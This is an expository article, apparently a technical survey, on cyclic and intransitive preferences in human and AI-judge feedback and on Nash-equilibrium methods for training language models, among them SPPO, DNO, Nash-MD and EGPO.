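Conclusions about the student with the five-step cycle depend heavily on the statistical test. He chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%. These rates sum to 2.15, above the limit of 2 for mixtures of rankings. But with 20 choices per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.17, so this excess alone could easily be chance. A proper test has to consider all such limits together and use a distribution suited to them. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne applied the correct distribution to Tversky's data in 1985, and only one of Tversky's violations of weak stochastic transitivity remained significant. A Bayesian analysis in 2005 again supported Tversky, but the models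 it compared did not include mixtures of rankings.

Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the mixture model on 107 data sets, including May's, that pooled the choices of many people. In 12 of them the rates fell outside the range that mixtures allow, and in four the difference was significant at the 5% level. Chance alone could produce about five such results among 107 data sets that fit the model. They concluded that violations across all their human and animal data were no more frequent than this error rate allows.

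This is good evidence against the claim that psychologists have shown people to be commonly intransitive, but it does not show that everyone is transitive, because pooled data can hide individual cycles. If half of a group cycled in one direction and half in the other, every pooled rate would be 50% and the test would detect no cycles. Separate evidence counts against Tversky's rule, which belongs to a family called lexicographic semiorders. Birnbaum (2010) devised three new tests of this family for risky choices and found few people whose choices fit any member of it.

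Tversky's theory suggests why pairwise labeling might still produce cycles. Suppose people compare options feature by feature, turn each difference into an advantage for one side, and add up the advantages. Tversky proved that with three or more features, this method guarantees transitive choices only if each advantage is proportional to the difference. In an extreme case, a labeler might pick whichever response is better on at least two of three qualities, such as accuracy, warmth and brevity. The labeler could then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, just as majority voting among three people can produce a Condorcet cycle. Tversky expected people to score each option separately when they see the options one at a time, and to compare feature by feature when they see the features one at a time. A labeler who sees two responses side by side can use either method.

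### Majorities in a group

Three consistent labelers can form a majority cycle, as in the earlier table, and so can a population of any size if a third of it holds each of those three rankings. How often this happens depends on which rankings people hold. If three labelers each pick one of the six rankings of A, B and C at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) give a cycle. The probability rises toward 8.8% as the number of labelers grows. Liu and colleagues instead randomly drew the share of the population holding each ranking, and about 6% of the draws gave a cycle.

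Those figures are for three responses, and a language model can write far more. Liu and colleagues prove two theorems about n responses and m labelers, where m is at least three and each labeler ranks all the responses without ties. Both have the form

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. In the first theorem (2.2), every ranking is equally likely. In the second (2.3), some responses are better than others, and each labeler draws a ranking from the Luce model. This model gives each response a positive weight λ. The labeler picks the first response with probability proportional to its weight, removes it, picks the next in the same way, and continues to the end. The second theorem requires all weights to lie between two fixed positive limits, and its constants depend on those limits and on the number of labelers.

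With three labelers and random rankings, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. A set of n responses can be split into n/3 triples that share no responses. Each triple is cyclic with probability 1/18, independently of the others, so the chance that none of them is cyclic is (17/18)^(n/3). This is 56% for 30 responses and 0.3% for 300. The chance that the whole set has no cycle is even lower, because overlapping triples can also be cyclic. But the expected proportion of cyclic triples is 5.6% regardless of the number of responses, so most triples in a large set are still transitive.

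The second theorem also holds the number of labelers fixed while the number of responses grows. If we fix the responses and add labelers instead, the cycles disappear whenever the weights differ. To see why, picture the Luce model as a race in which each response gets an independent random finishing time from an exponential distribution with rate λ, and the order of finish is the ranking. Whether response i finishes before response j depends only on those two times, which gives

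P(i ranked above j) = λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the weights as strengths. As more people vote, the majority in each pair therefore comes to favor the response with the larger weight, so the majority preferences rank the responses by weight.

| Weights of A, B and C | Chance of a cycle with 3 labelers | With very many labelers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
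| 6, 2, 1 | 1.4% | approaches 0% |

With the unequal weights, the probability of a cycle falls below one in a million by 101 labelers. Cycles persist only with equal weights, because the population is then exactly tied on every pair and chance decides each majority.

Liu and colleagues conclude from their theorems that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences accurately. That is true of the majorities in a small panel. But under the Luce model, a Bradley-Terry reward model can exactly match the preference rates of the population the panel is drawn from, and the panel's cycles are sampling noise. The limits on the weights also matter, because if the largest weight is ten times the smallest, even the worst response must beat the best one in 1 comparison out of 11, which is implausible when the worst response is gibberish. Real populations may not follow the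 Luce model at all. One divided into thirds, as above, would have a true cycle however many people voted, so data are needed to determine which case is closer to the truth.

### What preference datasets can show

A cycle can appear in a dataset only if the dataset contains at least three responses to the same prompt and labelers compared all three pairs. Many datasets don't meet this requirement. Others derive their pairs from rankings or ratings, which already put the responses in order, so no cycle can be observed.

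*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combines three existing collections into a dataset of 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. By far the largest collection, SHP-2, takes its preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. It counts answer A as preferred to answer B if A appeared later but still has a higher score. Every recorded preference therefore goes from a higher score to a lower one, so the preferences cannot form a cycle, even if voters would have produced one by comparing the answers in pairs. A second collection comes from Chatbot Arena, where users enter a prompt and compare two models' responses, so there is normally no third response that could complete a cycle.

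Pairs taken from a single ranking, such as A over B over C, cannot form a cycle, although pairs from several labelers' rankings can. OpenAI built the training data for its RLHF work from such rankings, according to *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024). Developers can also make pairs without judging the responses, for example by labeling a strong model's response as the winner and a weak model's as the loser, so that the pairs follow the order of the models.

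UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains four responses to each prompt, each rated on helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. The ratings on any one criterion give an order, but switching criteria between pairs can give a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses this to construct four test datasets of between 216 and 363 instances each. In one pattern, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds cycles from three of the criteria in a similar way. These datasets are useful for testing whether a model can represent a cycle, but they don't show that any labeler would switch criteria in this way.

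MT-Bench comes closer to what a direct count would need. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 80 questions with six models' responses to each, and part of it has human labels. Each question's six responses make 15 pairs and 20 triples, so the whole set has 1,200 first-turn pairs and 1,600 first-turn triples. The human-labeled part has 1,689 first-turn entries, an average of about 1.4 per pair. That might be enough to count cyclic triples, but it is too few to tell a true cycle from noise.

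| Data | What the labels record | Can a cycle appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | A choice between two responses | Not without a third response to the same prompt |
| Rankings turned into pairs | An ordering of several responses | Only between labelers |
| SHP-2 | Scores from votes | No |
| UltraFeedback | Ratings on four criteria | Only if the criterion changes between pairs |
| MT-Bench, human part | Choices among six responses | Yes, with few labels per pair |

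No one appears to have published a count of cycles in human choices between model responses. A convincing count would require the same people to compare all three pairs from a set of three responses many times, as the students in Tversky's study did with their options, and the data would have to record who made each choice. Without such a count, claims that cycles are common in human feedback, or absent from it, rest on theory and on analogies with other kinds of choice.

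### Inconsistent annotators

There is better evidence that human feedback is inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations do not express a real preference. Some people answer only because the task demands it. Others construct a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, or understand a word such as "helpful" differently from other annotators. The researchers propose to detect such answers by checking whether an annotator answers equivalent questions the same way.

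One study of two human feedback datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, found that inconsistency was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These figures measure how much the results depend on inconsistent annotators, not the proportion of answers that were inconsistent.

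Inconsistency is also different from a cycle. An annotator who rates the same response 40 one day and 70 the next is inconsistent, but ratings cannot form a cycle. When people compare pairs, however, inconsistent answers can look like cycles, as in the earlier example of noise. Suppose a labeler has a fixed ranking but gives the wrong answer with probability e, independently for each pair. A triple then comes out cyclic with probability

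e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

The first term covers the case where the labeler misjudges only the best and worst responses against each other. The second covers the case where the labeler misjudges both neighboring pairs but ranks the best above the worst. A labeler who errs 10% of the time would make 9% of triples cyclic even with no cyclic preferences. A labeler who guesses every time would make 25% cyclic, which is the maximum.

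### Cycles in AI judges

Developers also use language models as labelers, to produce training data and to evaluate other models. An AI judge can compare every pair at little cost, which makes cycles much easier to count. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge responses to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions. They compared three models at a time, presented each pair of responses in both orders, and averaged the results. Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on long answers, asking for each judgment three times and taking the majority. Tripathi and colleagues tested two Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback responses, also varying the order. They also name HelpSteer2 as a dataset, but their results table covers only UltraFeedback.

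| Study | Judge | Violations of transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | 7.6% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 10.8% |

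The percentages from different studies aren't directly comparable, because Jahan and colleagues leave out triples they consider untestable. For example, if B beats both A and C, the first two comparisons don't form a chain, so they exclude the triple. If their rates are proportions of the remaining triples, a judge that flipped coins would produce cycles 50% of the time instead of 25%, and their judges were further from guessing than they appear in the table.

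Much of what Xu and colleagues measured could be noise. By the formula above, a judge with a fixed ranking would reach GPT-4-Turbo's rates by misjudging 4% to 9% of pairs. It would have to misjudge 30% to 36% to reach GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates, which is not far from guessing. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not tell which responses were better and mostly followed its biases. GPT-4-Turbo's violations were most frequent when the three models being judged were similarly good. Noise would have the same effect, since close comparisons are the easiest to get wrong.

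Xu and colleagues found that position bias, a tendency to favor the response in a particular place, contributes significantly to transitivity violations but does not account for all of them. Among the judges Jahan and colleagues tested, swapping the two answers changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, Llama-4-Scout's by 1.7 and Gemini-2.5-flash's by 2.0. Their violation rates follow the same order, but three models are too few to establish a relationship.

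Irrelevant features can also sway a judge when it sees two responses together. Tripathi and colleagues took the response a judge had rejected and rewrote it in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style, with instructions not to change its factual content. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the two responses directly, but only 9% when it scored each one separately. This fits Tversky's idea that direct comparison draws attention to differences in single features. The experiment did not test whether these flips produce cycles.

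Asking for a ranking of three responses rules out cycles among them but not every inconsistency. When Tripathi and colleagues had the Llama judges rank A, B and a third response, replacing the third response reversed the order of A and B in 7% to 17% of cases. Pairs taken from any one of these rankings would be transitive, even though the order of A and B sometimes depended on the third response.

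A simple count also treats near misses and strong contradictions alike. If a judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, giving A a 49% chance against C counts the same as giving it no chance. Xu and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which is how far each pair's actual rate is from the rate predicted by combining the log-odds of the other two pairs. GPT-4-Turbo scored between 0.11 and 0.14, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 0.26. A score of zero means that the rates fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but a transitive judge can also score above zero.

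Averaging over prompts removed the cycles when Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models. None of the 1,140 possible triples of models was cyclic after averaging, though a few were when the researchers called the judge only once per comparison, with the two responses in random order. Pooling created a cycle in the Condorcet example, but it can also hide cycles. Even without cycles, the ranking depended on which opponent the researchers used. GPT-4o ranked above an earlier GPT-4 model when they compared both with Llama-3-70B, but below it when they compared both with Claude 3 Opus.

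It is unclear whether a judge's cycles are noise or something more regular. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* attributes most of them to noise because removing cycles improved results in several tasks. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests instead that a model switches between several coherent orderings, and that cycles appear only when its choices are pooled. Repeating each comparison many times could help tell the two explanations apart, since cycles from random error around one ranking should disappear, while cycles from switching between orderings can persist.

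## What does it mean to train a model to a Nash equilibrium instead?

Bradley-Terry training, DPO and IPO all reduce pairwise preferences to one number per response. Game-theoretic methods instead keep the preference rate for each pair of responses and train toward a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy exists even when the preferences form a cycle, although it may have to choose randomly among several responses.

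### The preference game

Two players see the same prompt, and each offers a response. A person, or a model that predicts people's choices, picks one of the two, and each player's payoff is the chance of winning that comparison. Players may choose their responses at random, so a player's strategy is a policy. Policy π beats policy π′ at the rate

P(π beats π′) = Σ π(y | x) · π′(y′ | x) · P(y preferred to y′ | x)

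where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. The two payoffs always add up to one, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for the policy with the best worst case, meaning the one whose lowest win rate against any opponent is as high as possible.

In the running example, labelers prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 60%, so each reply loses to one of the others more often than it wins. A player who always offers A wins 40% of the time against C, one who always offers B wins 10% against A, and one who always offers C wins 40% against B.

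Randomizing solves this problem. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the players can randomize over a finite set of options, the best win rate v that the first player can guarantee equals the lowest rate to which the second player can hold the first. The preference game has the same rules for both players, so the second player can also guarantee v, which holds the first player to 1 − v. Then v = 1 − v, so v is one half. Some policy therefore wins at least half the time against every opponent, even if preferences are not transitive. If both players use such a policy, called a Nash policy, neither can gain by switching to another, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

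### The equilibrium of the running example

The Nash policy here offers A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 2/3. To check this, compute how often each reply wins against the mixture:

| Reply | Against A (1/6) | Against B (1/6) | Against C (2/3) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

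Every reply wins exactly half the time, so every mixture of replies does too, and no opponent can do better.

C gets most of the probability because the policy must not lose on average to an opponent who always offers A. That opponent wins 90% of the time when the policy offers B, which is 40 percentage points above an even chance, and 40% of the time when the policy offers C, which is 10 points below. To break even, the policy has to offer C four times as often as B. In any cycle of three replies, each reply's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

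Bradley-Terry training ranks A first, but the Nash equilibrium gives A and B the same probability. If A beat B 95% of the time instead of 90%, A's Borda count would rise, but its equilibrium probability would fall from 16.7% to 15.4%, and C's would rise to 69.2%.

The Bradley-Terry ranking changed with how often labelers compared each pair, but the equilibrium depends only on the rates at which they prefer one response to another. If the model can write C in five ways that labelers treat alike, those five texts together still get 2/3 of the probability, divided among them in any proportions. Munos and colleagues point out that a model that takes both responses as input can learn the preference rate for each pair regardless of how often the pair occurs, at least with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. With limited data, it will still be more accurate for the pairs it sees often.

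### From voting theory to language models

Social choice theorists, who study how to combine the preferences of a group's members, found this solution long before language models existed. They call it a maximal lottery, which is a random choice among candidates that no other random choice beats in expected votes. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) call it the minimax winner and credit it to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984, among others.

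Miroslav Dudík and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning under the name "von Neumann winner" in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015). In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses two options and observes which one wins. The best choice may depend on a context, such as a description of a web user or, for a language model, the prompt. Dudík and colleagues treat each policy, a rule for choosing an action in every context, as a single option. The existence result for ordinary options then applies to the matrix of rates at which policies beat each other.

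Munos and colleagues first circulated their language model version in 2023 as Nash learning from human feedback. In one of their examples, three groups of people compare three responses. The first group prefers y₂ to y₁, the second prefers y₁ to y₃, the third prefers y₃ to y₂, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the first group makes up 30% of the population and the others 35% each, the Nash policy produces y₁ and y₂ 35% of the time each and y₃ 30% of the time. A policy that maximizes a Bradley-Terry reward produces only y₁. If the first group grows to slightly more than a third, with the others still equal, the reward-maximizing policy switches entirely to y₂, while the Nash policy's probabilities change by only a few points.

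### When one response is enough

A Nash policy does not always randomize. Liu and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that, without exact ties, the game has an equilibrium in which both players always offer a single response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. When a Condorcet winner exists, that equilibrium is the only one.

If always offering y is an equilibrium, then no response beats y more than half the time, and since there are no ties, y beats all the others. Conversely, if y is a Condorcet winner, then against any other policy it wins half the time when the opponent also offers y and more than half the time when the opponent offers anything else. Every other policy therefore loses to always offering y and can't be a Nash policy.

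Without a Condorcet winner, the Nash policy must mix at least three responses. If it mixed only two, one of them would beat the other and so would win more than half the time against the mixture.

A cycle alone doesn't force the policy to randomize. In Liu and colleagues' four-response example, the Nash policy always gives y₄, which beats all three responses in the cycle. Bradley-Terry training also ranks y₄ highest.

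The two approaches can disagree even when there is no cycle. In the earlier example, the reward model ranked B above A, the Condorcet winner, because B beat C by a wide margin. The Nash policy always offers A instead. Some of the difference therefore comes from how the two approaches weigh large and small majorities.

If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, the response with the highest score is the Condorcet winner, and Swamy and colleagues note that the minimax winner is then the policy that maximizes the reward. The two can differ when a developer has to choose from a limited set of policies. Suppose one policy's responses always score 0, while another's score 10 in 30% of cases and −2 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average score, 1.6, but wins only 38% of comparisons with the first. Munos and colleagues likewise show that maximizing a correct Bradley-Terry score may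 not maximize the chance of winning.

Liu and colleagues also estimate how often a Condorcet winner exists, under the same Luce model assumptions as their second theorem on cycles. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the probability of a winner among n responses falls as 1/√n with three labelers and as n^(−2/3) with five. They conclude that Nash policies will usually mix responses. Like the theorem on cycles, this result applies to small panels. With enough labelers and unequal weights, a Condorcet winner exists and the Nash policy outputs only that response.

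### Adding the reference model

Munos and colleagues also bring in the KL penalty from RLHF. They subtract it from each player's payoff and add the opponent's penalty, so that the payoffs still sum to a constant:

P(π beats π′) − τ · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) + τ · KL( π′ ‖ π_ref )

They prove that this regularized game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, which satisfies

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = P(y beats π | x) / τ + a constant for each prompt

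This is almost the formula for IPO's best policy, except that a response's win rate is measured against the policy itself instead of a fixed distribution. If the policy produces A more often, C's win rate rises, and the equilibrium must reflect that.

The table compares several policies for the running example, starting from equal reference probabilities. The last column gives the reply that wins most often against each policy.

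| Policy | A | B | C | Strongest reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization, penalty near zero | 100% | 0% | 0% | C wins 60% |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 67% | 9% | 24% | C wins 56% |
| Nash, τ = 0.1 | 39% | 13% | 48% | C wins 53% |
| Nash, τ = 0.01 | 19% | 15% | 66% | C wins 50.5% |
| Nash, no penalty | 17% | 17% | 67% | All win 50% |

Researchers measure how far a policy is from equilibrium by its duality gap, the best win rate any opponent can achieve against it minus its own worst win rate. Without a penalty, the gap is 20 percentage points for the first policy in the table and zero for the last.

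### Why training can go in circles

We can solve the game by hand when there are only three replies, but with a language model, developers have to approach the equilibrium through repeated training. The obvious procedure, making each new policy the best response to the previous one, fails because the policies cycle. A policy that offers A leads to one that offers C, then B, then A again.

Smaller steps help. Most Nash methods aim at some version of the update

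log π_new(y) = (1 − ητ) · log π_t(y) + ητ · log π_ref(y) + η · P(y beats the opponent) + a constant

where π_t is the current policy and η sets the step size. The first two terms blend the current policy with the reference model. The third raises the probability of responses that win often. The main theoretical difference between the methods is the choice of opponent.

| Method | Opponent | Penalty in the theory | Which policy approaches equilibrium |
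|---|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO, DNO | Current policy | None | Average of all policies |
| Nash-MD | Blend of current policy and reference | Yes | Last policy |
| EGPO | Trial update of current policy | Yes | Last policy |

When the opponent is the current policy and there is no penalty, the policies can still circle the equilibrium, although their average approaches it. In the running example, A gains probability first because it wins 60% of the time against an equal mixture. A's advantage comes from beating B, so C overtakes A in win rate only when B's share falls below 1/6. With η = 1, this takes six rounds. If training stops before then, it will have moved toward A throughout, much as Bradley-Terry training does.

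To use the average policy, a developer would have to keep every past model and choose one at random for each response. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, consider this impractical for large models, so they and others look for guarantees about the last policy.

### Self-play without a penalty

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), by Swamy and colleagues, trains one policy against itself. Earlier methods trained two policies against each other, which takes more memory and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that the second policy is unnecessary. Because the game is symmetric, two copies that start out identical and learn by the same rule get the same feedback and remain identical.

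In practice, SPO samples several attempts at a task, compares them in pairs, and uses each attempt's share of wins as its reward. The guarantee covers any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average performance eventually matches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. After T rounds, the average policy is within 2 · Reg(T) / T of the minimax winner, where Reg(T) is the accumulated shortfall relative to that fixed choice. Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks, not language models. When they created cyclic preferences by combining groups that disagreed, SPO consistently found the minimax winner, while the method with a reward model always settled on a deterministic policy.

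SPPO, a separate method with almost the same name, applies the idea to language models. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from the update above with τ = 0. A survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), sets out the steps. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a judge estimates how often each response beats the others, and training then minimizes

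( log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) − η · ( P(y beats π_t | x) − 1/2 ) )²

A response that wins 60% of the time should therefore gain 0.1η in log-probability. The 1/2 replaces a rescaling term that would be hard to compute. That term is close to η/2 when η is small, because a policy wins half the time against itself.

Wu and colleagues used 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and PairRM, a judge with 0.4 billion parameters. They measured win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached 28.53%, a gain of more than 11 percentage points, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 38.77%. The theoretical guarantee again applies to the average policy, while these scores are for individual trained models. *S-SPPO* (2026) points out that the judge's win rates can be far from 50% even when two responses mean nearly the same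 thing, and it adjusts the margin according to how similar the responses are.

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO; Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy in rounds, using large batches. In each round, the policy writes new responses, and a classification loss moves its implicit rewards toward the responses' win rates against that policy. Rosset and colleagues prove that the policies converge to the equilibrium on average and that the error in each round is bounded when data are limited. The length-adjusted win rate of Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 7% to 33%. GPT-4 judged responses during training and also contributed some for the model to learn from, so the experiment combines self-play with learning from a stronger model.

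### Methods that guarantee the last policy

In Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model. To construct it, Munos and colleagues raise the current policy's probabilities to the power 1 − ητ, multiply them by the reference probabilities to the power ητ, and rescale. The next policy then shifts probability from this blend toward responses that beat it. With a suitable schedule of step sizes, the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium to the policy after T steps is at most

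8 / ( τ² · (T + 1) )

For τ = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.01 only after about 80,000 steps, although actual progress may be faster. The theorem also assumes that training can set each response's probability separately. A language model shares its weights across all responses, so the practical version of the algorithm, Nash-MD-PG, approximates the update with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Munos and colleagues tested this version on summarizing posts, using PaLM 2 Large to compare the summaries. They varied how much weight the reference model had in the opponent. With a weight of 0.125, the trained model beat an RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons and a model trained by pure self-play in 59.2%. A model trained only against the reference model did much worse, beating the RLHF model in 14.8% of comparisons. This is probably because the reference model soon became too easy to beat, since even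 this policy won 94.3% of the time against it. Munos and colleagues did not claim that their method was superior, and they cautioned that the RLHF model used a reward model while theirs used a preference model, so the quality of those two models could affect the comparison.

Extragradient preference optimization (EGPO) takes two steps per update. It first makes a trial update against the current policy. Then it returns to the current policy and makes the real update against the trial policy. If A is gaining probability in a way that will soon benefit C, the trial policy already gives A more probability, so the real update responds to C's advantage earlier. This reduces the policy's tendency to circle.

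Zhou and colleagues prove that the distance between EGPO's last policy and the regularized equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step, down to a limit that depends on noise in the preferences. With a very small penalty and exact preferences, the last policy also comes close to the equilibrium of the original game. But the step size η must be at most 1 / (τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. With τ = 0.1 and three responses, the bound on the error halves about every 49 steps. With 1,000 responses, each halving takes about 14,000 steps. A language model has far more possible responses than that, so the theorem doesn't predict how quickly a real model will learn.

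In their language model experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters on safety prompts. A second Gemma model, which they had fine-tuned on public preference data, supplied the preferences. They selected two checkpoints for each method:

| Method | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|
| EGPO | 76.9% and 77.4% |
| Nash-MD | 72.8% and 72.9% |
| Magnetic preference optimization | 71.9% and 70.2% |
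| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2% and 55.1% |

EGPO also won 53% to 56% of direct comparisons with Nash-MD. The same preference model was used to train and evaluate the policies, so the results measure how well each algorithm optimizes its objective, not whether people would prefer the responses.

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) later proved convergence without a penalty in some cases. It studies optimistic multiplicative weights, another method based on a prediction of the opponent's next move. If some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability, the method's last policy approaches the original equilibrium at a steady exponential rate after an initial phase. The running example satisfies this condition, but the four-response example doesn't because its only Nash policy always offers y₄. Real prompts are unlikely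 to satisfy it either, since a gibberish response that loses to everything has zero probability in any equilibrium.

These results mostly assume that the preference rates are available. Learning them during training is harder because the policy has to perform well against opponents that adapt to it. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) says the theory of this problem is still limited. Zeng and colleagues call the design of Nash algorithms delicate and say that the last policy converges only if updates are careful and conservative.

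The methods are also limited because they use only average win rates. A response that half the population always chooses and half always rejects has the same win rate as one that everyone chooses half the time. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with measures that give more weight to bad outcomes. In the paper's experiments, this improved win rates on safety without a statistically significant loss in general preference win rates.

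### Whether the gains come from cycles

Nash methods usually collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses in every round, while standard DPO learns from a fixed dataset. A Nash method could therefore outperform standard DPO because of the fresh data, even if the preferences contain no cycles.

The two explanations overlap in theory. Suppose a developer keeps a Bradley-Terry reward model but refits it in every round on pairs drawn from the current policy. In the running example, the fitted scores were equal when C was four times as common as A or B, which are the proportions of the Nash policy. This happens because the scores are equal exactly when every response wins half the time against the policy. With unlimited data and freely varying scores, repeated reward training could therefore settle at the same mixture, or it might circle around it. The reward model could never represent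 the cycle, but refitting it on new data each round would compensate for that.

IPO shows the same overlap. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Daniele Calandriello and colleagues that repeatedly optimizing the IPO loss on data the model itself generates is equivalent to looking for the Nash equilibrium.

Several experiments report gains even though their feedback could not contain the relevant cycles. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies a Nash method to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. For each prompt, the current model produces eight images, and five scoring models rank them. The image with the best average rank becomes the winner, and the one with the worst becomes the loser. The average ranks put the eight images in order, so no cycle is possible among them.

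Even so, the method did better than an online version of DPO that also used new images. With the SDXL image model and a varied set of prompts called Parti-Prompts, its average win rate against the original model was 77.0%, compared with 72.0% for online DPO. These win rates came from the same five scoring models, so part of the gain may reflect those models' biases. Hu and colleagues also varied how strongly the penalty tied the new policy to the original model and to the previous policy. Using only the original model gives online DPO, and using only the previous policy gives pure self-play. A mixture worked best overall, so the gain probably came from the form of the penalty.

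DNO's results have a similar limitation. According to Wu and colleagues, its practical version uses the DPO loss and builds pairs from GPT-4's numerical scores for each response. If so, the preferences for any one prompt were already transitive.

Wu and colleagues control better for fresh data by comparing SPPO with iterative versions of DPO and IPO. SPPO did better on several benchmarks, where the other two tended to get worse as training continued. But SPPO also uses a different loss, which sets a target for each response separately. DPO and IPO control only the gap between two responses and can widen it without making the better response more likely. The comparison therefore shows that fresh data doesn't fully explain SPPO's advantage, but not that the advantage comes from handling cyclic preferences.

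In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, magnetic preference optimization beat Nash-MD in direct comparisons, although Nash-MD had the higher win rate against the reference model. They describe this as non-transitive behavior by their preference model, but both methods beat the reference model, so the three can still be ranked and there is no cycle. The rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, but only by one to three percentage points. Munos and colleagues' results do contain a cycle. Self-play beat one version of Nash-MD-PG 50.1% of the time, that version beat the RLHF model 50.1% of the time, and the RLHF model beat self-play 51.1% of the time. Margins this small could easily be noise.

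The clearest evidence that cycles matter comes from control tasks in which Swamy and colleagues built cycles into the preferences. But SPO also learned from fewer samples than the reward-based method when the preferences were fully transitive, so it had an advantage unrelated to cycles. To separate the two effects in a language model, researchers could run one algorithm twice with the same prompts and the same amount of fresh data. The judge would use the original preference rates in one run and the closest rates that Bradley-Terry scores can produce in the other. Any difference between the runs would come from what the scores leave out.

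## Can a preference model store cycles, and does that help?

The Nash methods need a preference rate for every pair of responses. The simplest way to supply these rates is a pairwise preference model, a language model that reads the prompt and both responses together and predicts which one people prefer. Munos and colleagues gave theirs a text and two summaries, with an instruction to answer 1 or 2. Such a model makes a separate prediction for each pair, so its predictions don't have to fit a ranking and can form any cycle.

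This flexibility requires much more computation when there are many responses to compare. Comparing every pair among K responses takes K(K − 1)/2 calls to the model, while a reward model needs only K. For thirty responses, that is 435 calls instead of 30. The prediction can also depend on which response comes first, because a language model processes the first response before it reaches the second. For example, it might give A a 60% chance of being preferred when A comes first, but only a 45% chance when B comes first. Shuffling the order during training reduces this inconsistency, but *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports, without giving figures, that the predictions remain highly asymmetric. Averaging the predictions from the two orders removes the inconsistency but doubles the number of calls.

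### Responses as vectors

The General Preference Model (GPM), which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduced, processes each response only once. It turns the response into a vector, and a fixed formula then combines two vectors into a preference. In the smallest version, each response i has two numbers, a_i and b_i, and

s(i over j) = a_i · b_j − b_i · a_j

P(i preferred to j) = σ( s(i over j) )

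Here s is the log-odds that i beats j. The formula is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping i and j only changes the sign of s. The probability that i beats j and the probability that j beats i therefore always add up to one.

When both vectors have length one, s is the sine of the angle from i to j, measured counterclockwise. Suppose three replies have vectors 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, −0.866)

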